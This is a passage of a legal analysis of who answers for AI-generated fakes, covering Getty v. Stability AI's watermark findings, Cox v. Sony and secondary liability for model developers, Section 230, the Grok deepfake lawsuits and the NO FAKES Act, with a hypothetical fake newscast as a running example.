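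The New York Times has made a dilution claim against OpenAI and Microsoft. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss similar claims against the two companies by the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers. The federal dilution statute exempts "all forms of news reporting and news commentary". *Journalistic Implications of AI*, a student law review article, considers this exemption OpenAI's most obvious defence. It might cover a chatbot's imperfect summary of real news, but applying it to an event the model invented would be strange, since nobody had reported anything.

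The publishers of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post have also accused Perplexity of attributing invented text to them. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that the Manhattan court had jurisdiction and declined to move the case to California, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. The ruling decided only where the case would be heard, though it is sometimes described as a victory over Perplexity's use of news.

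In response to copyright claims by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, Perplexity argued that infringing answers result from what users type and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). In August 2026 it asked a judge to narrow CNN's lawsuit, arguing that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

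This argument is more plausible when a chatbot copies an article than when it invents one. A user who asks for the full text of a newspaper article has at least requested the copy they receive, but a user who asks for a real Guardian article about the Nova festival has not requested a false one about Nova Scotia.

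## Getty Images v. Stability AI: a real agency's watermark on generated pictures

Perplexity's argument that users cause whatever its software produces resembles one that an English judge rejected after a trial. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and other businesses, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. Some of those pictures carried Getty's watermark, although Getty had nothing to do with them.

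Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023 and dropped most of its copyright case near the end of the trial in June 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the rest that November in the High Court of England and Wales (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025). She found that Stability had infringed Getty's trademarks, but only in a few respects. She had heard witnesses and experts from both sides, whereas the ruling against Cohere assumed that the publishers' account was true.

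### How a model learns a watermark

Every picture on Getty's main website carries a grey translucent banner with the company's name and, for photographs, the photographer's name underneath. Customers who pay for a licence receive a copy without the banner. Getty's other site, iStock, marks its pictures the same way. Stability admitted that Stable Diffusion's training data included at least some images from Getty's websites.

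During training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the model predicts that noise with the help of the caption. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that control how it works, to improve its predictions. To generate a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. It does not keep a library of photographs. The full collection from which Stability drew its training data takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file.

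A pattern shared by many training pictures affects the model's weights much more than a single picture does. If one photograph appears hundreds of times in the training data, the model may memorise all of it. Getty's banner appears on many unrelated photographs with different captions, so the model can learn the banner separately and add it to new scenes. The experts for both sides agreed on this explanation. The words "vector art", a style of digital drawing, often produced iStock's watermark when used in a prompt, and "news photo" could produce Getty's.

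This could happen to any outlet that marks its pictures consistently. If a fictional broadcaster, Tarn Television, showed its logo in the same corner of every bulletin, a video model trained on those bulletins might learn to add the logo when it generates a news desk. Someone who asked only for a newsreader at a desk could then get a fake Tarn bulletin.

### Which versions produced the marks

Both sides agreed that Getty had to prove, for each version of the model, that at least one user in the United Kingdom had received a picture with Getty's watermark and, separately, that at least one had received a picture with iStock's. A single instance of each was enough because Stability did not argue that a few watermarks were too trivial to matter.

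Getty could not trace any picture to an ordinary British user, but it had pictures and complaints that people elsewhere had posted online, including one from a user who had asked version 2.1 for a "photo of two girls hugging". Smith saw no reason to think the model behaved differently in Britain, and inferred that at least one person there must have had the same experience.

| Version | Released | Getty mark reached a UK user | iStock mark reached a UK user | Infringement found |
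|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Yes | Yes | iStock mark only |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Yes | Not proved | Getty mark, version 2.1 only |
| XL | 2023 | Not proved | Not proved | None |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Not proved | Not proved | None |

For the first row, Stability was responsible only for pictures that people generated on its own computers, either through DreamStudio, a website for the general public, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. For version 2, Stability was also responsible for copies that people downloaded.

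### Proving what real users saw

Getty's solicitors ran their own tests, many of them with captions copied from Getty's website. The copied captions produced plenty of watermarks, but Smith disregarded those results because nothing showed that ordinary users typed such captions. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and it was a phrase anyone might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert". She accepted the tests that used "news photo" and "vector art" because there was evidence that real people use those phrases.

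Investigators' tests were enough to get the newspapers' case against Cohere past an early stage. Smith's approach suggests that similar evidence may fail at an English trial if the prompts are artificial.

Getty had even more trouble with the later versions. In its main tests, all 2,600 attempts to get a watermark from XL and version 1.6 failed. Separate tests produced four watermarked pictures, but three came from prompts that copied or reworded Getty's captions, and the prompt for the fourth included Getty's name. Getty's staff and lawyers also searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and found nobody who had seen a watermark from either version after its release. Stability's internal messages showed its engineers removing watermarked images from the training data before XL launched. Smith concluded that the filtering had worked well enough to keep the marks away from ordinary users.

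Stability's tests, by contrast, were too small to show much. It took 1,000 random prompts from real users, sent 4,000 requests to each of four versions and got no watermarks, even from version 1.4, which it accepted had produced them for the public. If each request is treated as an independent trial, getting no watermarks in 4,000 attempts is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 1 in 1,300. At that rate, about 130,000 of the 170 million pictures that DreamStudio's users had made by October 2022 would have carried a watermark.

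Stability held better evidence in the more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated. Its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and handing them over would be disproportionate, and Getty's lawyers did not pursue disclosure further. Smith held that Getty could not later complain about the lack of disclosure. A random sample might have been a sensible compromise. If one picture in 10,000 carried a watermark, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten.

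### Who uses a mark that nobody asked for

Under UK trademark law, defendants infringe only if they use the mark in their own commercial communications. Such use requires active behaviour and some control over it. The EU's highest court had held that Google did not use a trademark by selling it to advertisers as a search keyword, and that Amazon did not use a perfume brand by storing bottles for another seller. Stability argued that it too only supplied a tool, and that the person typing the prompt was responsible for the picture.

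Hany Farid, who also commented on the fake Kimmel monologues, was Getty's technical expert. He compared Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, in which an artist controls every pixel. He said a Stable Diffusion user can write a detailed prompt, but then pushes a button and loses control over what comes out.

Smith agreed that users had only partial control. They did not choose the training data, and they did not want watermarks, which spoil a picture for most purposes. Stability was responsible for the training data and could have filtered it better, so she held that Stability, rather than the user, was using the marks. Stability's terms and conditions, which placed responsibility on the user, did not change this.

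This reasoning is convincing for a watermark the user didn't ask for, but it would not necessarily apply to a deliberate fake. Getty had agreed before the trial not to rely on any prompt that contained its own trademarks. Smith also thought that people who deliberately misuse the model would not hold Stability responsible for a watermark on the result. A scammer who asks for Helen Marsh at the Tarn desk, with the Tarn logo behind her, has chosen the logo, so Stability's argument that the user is responsible would be much stronger. The scammer can also paste the logo onto a finished picture without using the model.

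### Who might be confused

English judges assess confusion from the point of view of an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and careful. The claimant can win if a significant proportion of such people would be confused, even if many others would not. Smith identified three groups of average consumers: those who download the model, those who connect to it through the API, and those who use DreamStudio. She thought all of them would pay at least moderate attention to the pictures. She also thought the downloaders would read the page describing the model, but that most would not read a dense licence behind a link.

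The first two groups have some technical knowledge, and many would realise that the watermark came from the training data. They would not think that Getty had supplied the picture, but a significant proportion might assume that Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability. DreamStudio's users were more likely to think that the picture itself came from Getty. Judge McMahon found confusion plausible in the Cohere case for a similar reason.

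Smith relied partly on a message that an American user sent to Getty in October 2022. More than half of the pictures from one of his prompts had an iStock watermark, and he asked whether he could legally use them and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When Getty denied any affiliation, he replied that he had "kind of assumed as much". Stability argued that this showed he was never confused, but Smith disagreed. One ambiguous message is weak evidence, but English courts can find a likelihood of confusion without evidence that anyone was actually confused.

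Getty also asked the judge to consider people who see a generated picture after someone else shares it. She refused, because Getty had not included this in its written case and the only users known to have shared watermarked pictures were pointing out how odd they were. The refusal matters a great deal to news organisations, because fake news pictures are almost always seen by people who did not generate them. A newspaper could raise the argument again if it had evidence that people were passing off such pictures as its own.

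### The infringements and their limits

If a defendant uses an identical mark for identical goods or services, a UK trademark owner doesn't have to prove confusion. Getty won on this basis for iStock's watermark in version 1 of Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a picture of spaceships that clearly showed the iStock name. Getty's side had generated it with a "vector art" prompt.

The best example of Getty's own watermark from a real user was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden made with version 2.1, but the watermark read "imaiges". Because of the extra letter, the mark was not identical to Getty's, so Getty won on the second basis, which requires a similar mark and a likelihood of confusion. The iStock watermarks also met that test.

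Smith found no infringement involving Getty's own watermark in version 1 because Getty's lawyers had not made arguments about suitable examples, though she accepted that British users had received pictures with that watermark. After seeing a draft of the judgment, the lawyers asked her to consider 17 more pictures, but she said it was too late.

The generated watermarks vary, so a ruling on one does not settle whether another infringes. The same model version may produce a clear watermark that infringes and a grey smudge that does not. Smith said the number of infringing pictures in Britain could not be determined from the evidence, and she called her findings "extremely limited".

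Getty's trademark registrations dated from 2001 to 2012 and did not mention AI. The judge decided that generating pictures on Stability's own computers counted as "digital imaging services", but that the pictures were not "photographs". A newspaper whose registration covers only newspapers and photographs would therefore probably have to prove confusion.

### Passing off and damage to reputation

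Getty's lawyers said that its passing-off claim would succeed or fail with the trademark case and made almost no separate argument for it. Stability pointed out that passing off may not cover confusion that begins only after a customer has chosen the product, and its users had signed up or downloaded the model before they saw any watermark. Smith had doubts about Getty's position but declined to decide the claim, because nobody had argued it properly and it seemed to add nothing to the trademark findings.

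If the objection is correct, an organisation that relies on passing off because it has no registered trademark, such as a small news site, might have no claim against a developer whose paying users receive pictures with the organisation's logo.

Getty also brought a claim broadly like American dilution, which needs no proof of confusion. It alleged three kinds of harm, and the judge rejected all of them:

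- Getty said that the generated watermarks made its name less distinctive. It had to show that they had changed how its customers behaved, or were seriously likely to. Getty suggested that people would use Stable Diffusion to avoid paying for a licence, but such a person would end up with another watermarked picture.
- Getty said that the watermarks damaged its reputation by appearing on pornographic, distorted or fake pictures. Its tests had produced at least 1,000 images of the singer Miley Cyrus, and 19 of those that showed her partly undressed had watermarks. The judge had no evidence that any ordinary user had received such a picture.
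- Getty said that Stability took unfair advantage of its reputation. The judge could not see what Stability gained from a watermark that made people throw the picture away.

As part of its second argument, Getty said that its name on a news photograph guarantees that the photograph is genuine, and that watermarks on generated pictures would weaken this guarantee. Smith did not reject the idea in principle, but she found no evidence that anyone had used Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes that spread misinformation under Getty's mark. An agency that could present several such fakes in court, and show that editors had begun to doubt its real photographs, would have a much better case.

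### Developers that publish only the weights

Some developers let people download a model's weights and run the model on their own computers. These developers then never see the prompts or the pictures, and might expect not to be responsible for either.

The ruling gives such developers limited protection. Researchers at a Munich university had released the downloadable copies of version 1 on their own web pages. Stability had provided computing power and helped with the launch, but Smith held that it was not directly liable for those copies. Getty had not argued that Stability and the researchers were jointly liable, so she did not consider whether helping with a release could be enough for liability.

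Version 2 was different because Stability had trained it and published the weights itself. Smith accepted that Stability had less control over downloaded copies than over DreamStudio, but she still held that Stability used the marks those copies generated. A developer that trains and releases a model therefore cannot escape an English trademark claim just by letting users run it themselves.

Filtering the training data is the best precaution for these developers. A company that runs its own model can also check prompts and finished pictures, but Farid explained that users of a downloaded model can remove those checks. The ruling does not settle who is responsible if a second company downloads the weights, trains the model further on a broadcaster's footage and publishes the result. On Smith's reasoning, the second company would be the more obvious defendant.

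### The appeal and what changed

On 16 December 2025 Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings (High Court of England and Wales, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She thought none of its three grounds had a real prospect of success. Two disputed that British users had encountered the watermarks, and the third disputed her view of the average consumer. She did let Getty appeal on the copyright question of whether a model can be an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists an appeal as pending. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that Getty was pursuing a parallel case in the United States.

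Stability gave the court a formal undertaking about its future conduct. By then it had retired every model version covered by the findings, so the promise probably required little change. Retiring a version does not delete copies people already downloaded.

The lawsuit may have had more effect before the trial. In March 2023, less than two months after Getty sued, Stability's staff were removing watermarks from XL's training data and discussing whether it was prudent to launch a model that produced Getty's mark. But Stability had already tried to filter watermarks out of version 2 before the lawsuit, and users found the marks annoying. This commercial reason to remove stray logos would not lead a developer to prevent a convincing fake that a customer wants.

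This case would not help Helen Marsh if a model generated her face without Tarn's logo, because English law gives her no general right in her own image. In a consultation on copyright and AI that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, the UK government asked for evidence about digital replicas and discussed calls for a personality right, but it did not put forward a draft law. Such a right could let Marsh object to an unauthorised replica without proving that she had goodwill of her own or that anyone believed she had endorsed a product. Lawmakers would have to write exceptions for news reporting and satire.

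## Cox v. Sony: whether model developers answer for what users make

The English judge in Getty's case held Stability AI responsible for watermarks that nobody had requested. When a user asks for a fake, the victim would usually have to show that the developer is secondarily liable for the user's infringement. Until recently, American trademark and copyright law both let claimants do this by showing that a company knew a customer was infringing and kept serving them. In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that approach for copyright in *Cox v. Sony*, and lower courts now have to decide whether trademark law should change too.

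### The trademark test and how much a supplier must know

The Supreme Court set the trademark test in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982). Ives sold a prescription drug in blue and blue-red capsules, and makers of generic versions used the same colours. Ives alleged that some pharmacists were dispensing the generic capsules under its brand name. The Court said a supplier is liable for a customer's infringement if it intentionally induces the customer to infringe, or if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

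In The Trademark Reporter (2026), David Bernstein and four other lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton traced both parts of the test to older cases. In 1924 the Supreme Court held a drug company liable because its salesman had encouraged pharmacists to substitute its Quin-Coco for a competitor's Coco-Quinine. Coca-Cola lost a 1946 case against a rival whose cola some bars were serving to customers who had ordered Coca-Cola. The court reasoned that a supplier does not have to stop selling merely because some buyers might cheat.

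Judges disagree about how much a supplier must know. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller Tiffany argued that eBay knew people were selling counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on its site. A federal appeals court in New York held that eBay would be liable only if it knew which listings were fake, and eBay had promptly removed the ones Tiffany reported. But the court said that a company that suspects infringement cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the details, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

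Other courts have demanded more of flea markets and landlords. In *Luxottica v. Airport Mini Mall* (2019), an eyewear company had told a mall's landlords that some of their subtenants might be selling fakes, without saying which ones. An appeals court upheld the verdict against the landlords because a jury could reasonably expect them to look over 130 booths. Some trial judges have applied similar reasoning to online marketplaces.

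This disagreement matters to AI companies because every large developer knows that some people use its software for impersonation. Under *Tiffany*, that knowledge means little until the developer learns about a particular user. A judge who followed the flea-market cases could instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions. Software can search millions of generated videos for a known logo, which people could not do by hand, and it can do so faster than a landlord can inspect a mall.

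### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used a monitoring firm to find people sharing songs illegally, and over roughly two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent warnings, temporarily suspended some connections, and considered terminating a subscriber after thirteen notices. In that time it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

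A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court rejected one of the two grounds for the verdict and ordered a new assessment of damages, but it upheld Cox's liability for continuing to serve known infringers. On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, with all nine justices agreeing that Cox should win.

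Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

- The provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), for example, two companies had promoted their file-sharing software as a way to get copyrighted works.
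- The service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder survived a lawsuit in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a television programme and watch it later.

Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough under this rule.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the rule was too narrow and would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, in which a court can infer intent if the defendant was practically certain of the result. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox would still have won under her approach, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or coffee shop might share. But she warned that the majority's rule would let a company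 knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom another provider had cut off for piracy.

The decision has already affected lawsuits against other kinds of companies. News organisations suing OpenAI dropped their contributory copyright claims, and a federal judge in California applied *Cox* to eBay, an online marketplace, in July, as Goldman (2026) reported in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*. The claimant in that case had no lawyer, so it was a weak test of the ruling.

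Cox may also affect the publishers' lawsuit against Cohere. Judge McMahon let their contributory copyright claims proceed in November 2025 under the older test, which made a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. The publishers will probably now have to show that Cohere encouraged its users to copy articles, since a general-purpose language model has lawful uses. Their trademark claims are safer because those claims concern Cohere's own acts.

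### Whether the decision changes trademark law

The Trademark Reporter commentary argues that *Cox* will probably narrow trademark liability too. Neither the Copyright Act nor the Lanham Act mentions contributory liability. Judges developed both rules from general principles about helping wrongdoers, so it is hard to explain why the rules should differ. Companies also face similar difficulties policing their customers under either law. Finally, the Supreme Court said in the Betamax case that the trademark rule was the narrower of the two. If *Inwood* remains unchanged, the trademark rule is now the broader one, and claimants have a reason to recast copyright complaints as trademark complaints.

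If Bernstein and his colleagues are right, the flea-market and landlord rulings are in doubt, and wilful blindness may no longer be enough for liability. But they accept that the Supreme Court might have to overrule *Inwood* before knowledge-based liability disappeared completely.

The Court has since applied similar reasoning to patents. In *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), Amarin alleged that Hikma's labelling and marketing encouraged doctors to use its generic drug in a way that Amarin had patented. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, citing *Cox*. They held that inducement requires affirmative steps, and that vague statements plus speculation about how people will respond are not enough. Encouragement can be implicit, but it must be clear to its audience. The ruling is little help in judging whether *Inwood*'s knowledge test survives, because patent law has its own inducement statute.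 It is more useful as a guide to what inducement means.

There are also good arguments that trademark law should keep its own rules on secondary liability. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa (2026) explained that patents and copyright share a clause of the Constitution and reward people for creating things, while trademark law rests on a different clause and protects consumers from confusion. Ochoa himself sees no good reason for the rules to differ, but he expects appeals courts to disagree about it.

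For now, claimants can still rely on *Inwood*, because the majority in *Cox* did not discuss it and lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Court overturns it.

One appeals court applied *Inwood* in August 2026, less than five months after the Supreme Court reversed its copyright ruling against Cox. The drug company Gilead had sued several firms that supplied American patients with Turkish packages of its HIV medicine Biktarvy. The packages lacked some of the American safety information. Gilead also sued two companies that processed the claims, which replied that Gilead had never notified them of any infringement.

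The Fourth Circuit (2026) held that claimants can prove knowledge with a notice or with other evidence, but repeated that general knowledge about some percentage of customers is not enough. Some of the best evidence came from one company's own emails, in which an analyst wrote of "grave concerns" that the company was paying for imported medicines despite its policy against doing so. The court upheld a preliminary injunction, so the case could still end differently.

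If an employee on an AI developer's safety team writes that a particular account keeps making fake newscasts, that message could prove the developer's knowledge even if no broadcaster has complained. This could unfortunately encourage developers to investigate misuse less, although the rule against wilful blindness reduces that incentive.

On 22 July, in *Pepaj v. Barcode Corp.*, a trial judge in Washington dismissed a trademark claim against the landlord of a business accused of infringement. In a footnote, the judge left open whether a trademark claim must satisfy *Cox*, because this one came nowhere near doing so. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the landlord actively encouraged infringement, and it would be nonsensical to claim that a building was useful only for online infringement.

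### One fake newscast made with four tools

Suppose a scammer generates a bulletin in which Helen Marsh recommends a fake investment under Tarn's registered logo, then runs it as an advertisement. The scammer has infringed Tarn's trademark. Tarn's case against the developer depends on that infringement, because nobody can be secondarily liable unless someone else has broken the law. If the video were free political propaganda, Tarn might not prove any infringement under the Lanham Act.

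The table shows how Tarn's claim would probably turn out with four different tools.

| Tool | Under *Inwood* | Under *Cox*, if courts extend it to trademarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted video generator that ignored fifty notices about the scammer's account | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| The same generator without any notices | Probably not liable under *Tiffany*; uncertain under the flea-market cases | Not liable |
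| A model whose weights the scammer downloaded | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Service advertised for cloning newsreaders | Liable if its advertising encourages impersonation | Liable if its advertising encourages impersonation |

The fifty notices make the biggest difference in the first row. Under *Inwood*, the developer knew about one identified customer and kept generating videos for them. Tarn would still need to show that the notices were specific and arrived before the scammer made this bulletin. *Microtech Knives, Inc. v. Outdoors Online, LLC and Jon Janecek*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, describes a knife maker that lost to an online marketplace because the knife maker's letter had not given specific notice of infringement. Tarn should therefore send links to the videos, identify the account and include its trademark registration.

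Under *Cox*, fifty unanswered notices would do very little to make the developer liable, since 163,148 were not enough to make Cox liable. The generator has many lawful uses, and ignoring a complaint is not active encouragement.

Still, a video generator differs from an internet provider in ways that might persuade a judge. The generator's developer can see the account, the prompt and the finished video, while Cox couldn't see what its subscribers were doing or tell which member of a household was responsible. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, another fake might be practically certain after fifty accurate notices about one account, and the developer could be liable for aiding and abetting. Ochoa similarly criticized the majority for relying on the Betamax case without considering that Sony had no further involvement with a recorder after selling it. An online service has a continuing relationship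 with each customer and can end it.

Without the notices, the developer has only general knowledge of misuse. Tarn could try to prove wilful blindness, for instance with internal messages telling staff not to investigate accounts that generate newsreaders. Tarn might also rely on the flea-market cases if fake newscasts were widespread on the generator and the developer took no precautions.

The developer of the downloaded model is in much the same position as Sony after it sold a Betamax. The developer may not know who the scammer is, and it cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer. Some courts, including the federal appeals court for California, also hold a service provider liable only if it has some control over the infringer. The Fourth Circuit declined to adopt that requirement in Gilead's case, according to IP Update's *A prescription for liability*. Even without the requirement,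 Tarn would have trouble showing that the developer kept supplying someone it knew was infringing.

The service for cloning newsreaders is the only one that could lose under both tests, and much depends on how its advertisements are worded. "Make any newsreader sell your product" would be strong evidence of inducement, but "Create a digital double of your presenter" would not, because a broadcaster can lawfully clone its own staff with their consent. That lawful use would also make it difficult to prove that the service is tailored to infringement. Under *Hikma*, Tarn would not need to point to an explicit instruction to break the law. An advertisement showing famous newsreaders recommending investments might be clear enough to the people it was meant to attract.

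### Vicarious liability and the right of publicity

Vicarious liability is another form of secondary liability, and *Cox* did not change it. In copyright law, it applies to someone who has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and gains a direct financial benefit from the infringement. The defendant doesn't have to know about the infringement.

The appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A developer that charges for each video profits more directly from what its customers make. If the scammer altered a real Tarn broadcast, Tarn could argue that the developer profited from copyright infringement and could have stopped it by closing the scammer's account.

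This would help much less with the logo. Vicarious liability in trademark law usually requires something like a partnership between the defendant and the infringer, or joint control over the infringing product, and a scammer with an ordinary customer account is not the developer's partner.

It is less clear whether Marsh could hold a developer secondarily liable for violating her right of publicity. Most publicity statutes target whoever uses a person's identity, and no national rule covers those who help. She would probably have to rely on general state aiding-and-abetting law, which usually requires that the defendant knew about the wrong and substantially assisted it. Perfect 10, the adult publisher in the *CCBill* case on Section 230, made this kind of claim twice. In 2002 a federal judge in California thought the claim was likely to succeed against an age-verification service that worked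 with websites showing Perfect 10's models without permission. In 2007 an appeals court rejected a similar claim against Visa, without settling whether California law ever allows one.

Fifty notices from Marsh would be good evidence of knowledge, and generating her face and voice looks like substantial assistance. *Cox* doesn't control how courts interpret state law, so her claim might succeed even though Tarn's copyright claim failed. If the developer itself cloned her voice and sold it, as Lovo allegedly did to Lehrman and Sage, she would not need to rely on secondary liability.

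### Does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, so it would not protect a developer from Tarn's trademark claim. Under *CCBill*, it could still block Marsh's publicity claim in California. It could also block negligence or defamation claims anywhere.

Section 230 protects against liability only for information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A video model produces the picture and sound, so its developer seems at least partly responsible for creating them. In the investors' case against Meta, Judge Seeborg took a similar view of advertising text written by Meta's software. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230's protection, but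 the Court did not decide the issue.

Developers can reasonably reply that if a scammer types a script and asks for it in Marsh's voice, every false statement about the investment comes from the scammer. But Marsh's complaint is about her apparent presence in the video, which the model created. The developer's position is even weaker if the scammer asks only for "a famous newsreader recommending my fund" and the model chooses Marsh and writes her lines.

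If a developer generates the video bulletin and also shows it on its own social network, Section 230 might protect the decision to carry the video but not the act of generating it. This combination of roles was important in the lawsuits over Grok.

### The lawsuits over Grok

Users of the social network X could tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under someone's photograph and ask it to alter the picture. Grok would then post the result publicly. At the start of January 2026, many users asked it to undress people. According to a complaint summarised by the ABA Journal (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which 41% to 65% (roughly 1.8 million to 2.9 million) contained sexualised content.

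A South Carolina woman sued xAI that month. She said she had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini. Three other people later joined her proposed class action in California. Their case is about sexual images, not false endorsement, but it could establish whether people can sue a developer for building an unsafe image generator.

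Her claims include defective design and manufacture, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and violation of the right of publicity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Design and negligence claims avoid the problem in *Cox* because they concern xAI's own choices. The plaintiffs can argue that xAI should have built Grok with better safeguards, without having to prove that it intended users to abuse people.

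The courts had not ruled on that argument by the end of September. Judge P. Casey Pitts, who is also hearing Andrew Forrest's lawsuit against Meta, had allowed the plaintiffs to use pseudonyms. On 28 September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. These procedural wins for the plaintiffs are not evidence that Grok was defective or xAI negligent.

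xAI wanted the case in Texas because X's terms of service require users to sue there. It said three of the plaintiffs had accepted those terms by clicking a "Got it" button, as described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026). The fourth plaintiff was not alleged to have used X at all. A newsreader who had never opened an account with a video generator would similarly have a good argument that its terms did not bind her.

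Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, brought a separate case in New York, arguing that Grok is a defective product. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by suing elsewhere, and in August it asked the Texas court to let that lawsuit proceed (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). Having to defend a second lawsuit adds to the cost of suing a developer, even if xAI eventually loses.

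The Grok plaintiffs can take some encouragement from an earlier case. A mother sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge also let claims against Google proceed because of its alleged role in building the chatbot's underlying model. The argument that a chatbot can have a design defect has therefore survived an early challenge, though the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

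Marsh and Tarn should be cautious about relying on these cases, because product-liability law mainly compensates people for physical injury and property damage, and negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. Tarn complains that viewers trust it less. Marsh may also have suffered distress, but a false investment recommendation is very different from a sexual image or a death. A ruling against xAI might therefore make developers install safeguards that would also prevent fake newscasts, without giving broadcasters a claim of their own.

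### The case for and against developer liability

The practical case for making developers liable is that they are easier to find than scammers and can prevent many fakes at once. A developer that requires proof of consent before anyone can clone a well-known newsreader protects her from thousands of users she could never sue individually.

Liability could also make developers take complaints seriously. To illustrate the deterrence model with invented figures, suppose Tarn would have a 60% chance of winning $200,000 from a developer that ignored its notices. The expected cost of ignoring them would be $120,000, far more than paying an employee to review one account. If *Cox* applied and reduced Tarn's chance of winning to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $10,000. That might still justify reviewing this account, but it would give the developer much less reason to build a good complaints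 system. Justice Sotomayor raised the same concern when she noted that Cox was now free to abandon its warnings and suspensions.

The main argument against liability is that developers would block too much. Suppose a generator makes ten million videos a month, of which 1,000 are unlawful impersonations. A filter that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly blocks one lawful video in a thousand would stop 950 fakes and about 10,000 lawful videos. The lawful ones might include jokes, such as the video of the sleepy Danny Pell and his audience of sheep. A company that faces damages for each fake, but none for blocking lawful videos, has a strong incentive to use such a filter.

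Notices can cause the same problem. A politician could send fifty complaints about a satirist's account, and the developer might close it without deciding whether any of the videos was unlawful. The US government made a similar argument in support of Cox, warning that liability would give internet providers a "powerful incentive to err on the side of termination", as quoted in The Trademark Reporter. The argument is weaker for video generators, because losing access to one of them is much less serious than losing a household's internet connection.

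Developer liability also faces a constitutional objection. Minnesota banned technology that makes fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation, and xAI sued the state in July 2026. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that courts have yet to decide whether free-speech rights in AI output belong to the company, the person who wrote the prompt or the person who receives the result. In September, a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. A law that punished developers for fake newscasts would face a harder challenge, because many imitations of newsreaders comment on politics.

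For hosted generators, liability based on specific notices seems a sensible compromise. The developer doesn't have to monitor everything or guess which imitations are lawful before anyone complains. It can review the reported video and let the user explain it. *Inwood*, as the *Tiffany* court read it, already comes close to this rule for trademarks, which is a good reason for courts not to replace it with *Cox*.

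Even under this rule, a scammer whose account is closed could open another one, or download a model and run it without an account. Making developers liable for downloadable models as well could discourage researchers and small companies from releasing software with many legitimate uses. Liability for hosted services would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to run their own software. That could still prevent a large number of fakes, but a well-funded scam operation or a propaganda agency would probably continue.

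## The NO FAKES Act and the federal rule on impersonating businesses

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would settle part of the argument about who is responsible for digital replicas. It would give everyone a federal right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance, with fixed damages and explicit rules for platforms and toolmakers. It would do much less for impersonated organisations. They already have some protection under a rule that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced since April 2024, but only the government can sue under it.

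### A right in one's own voice and face

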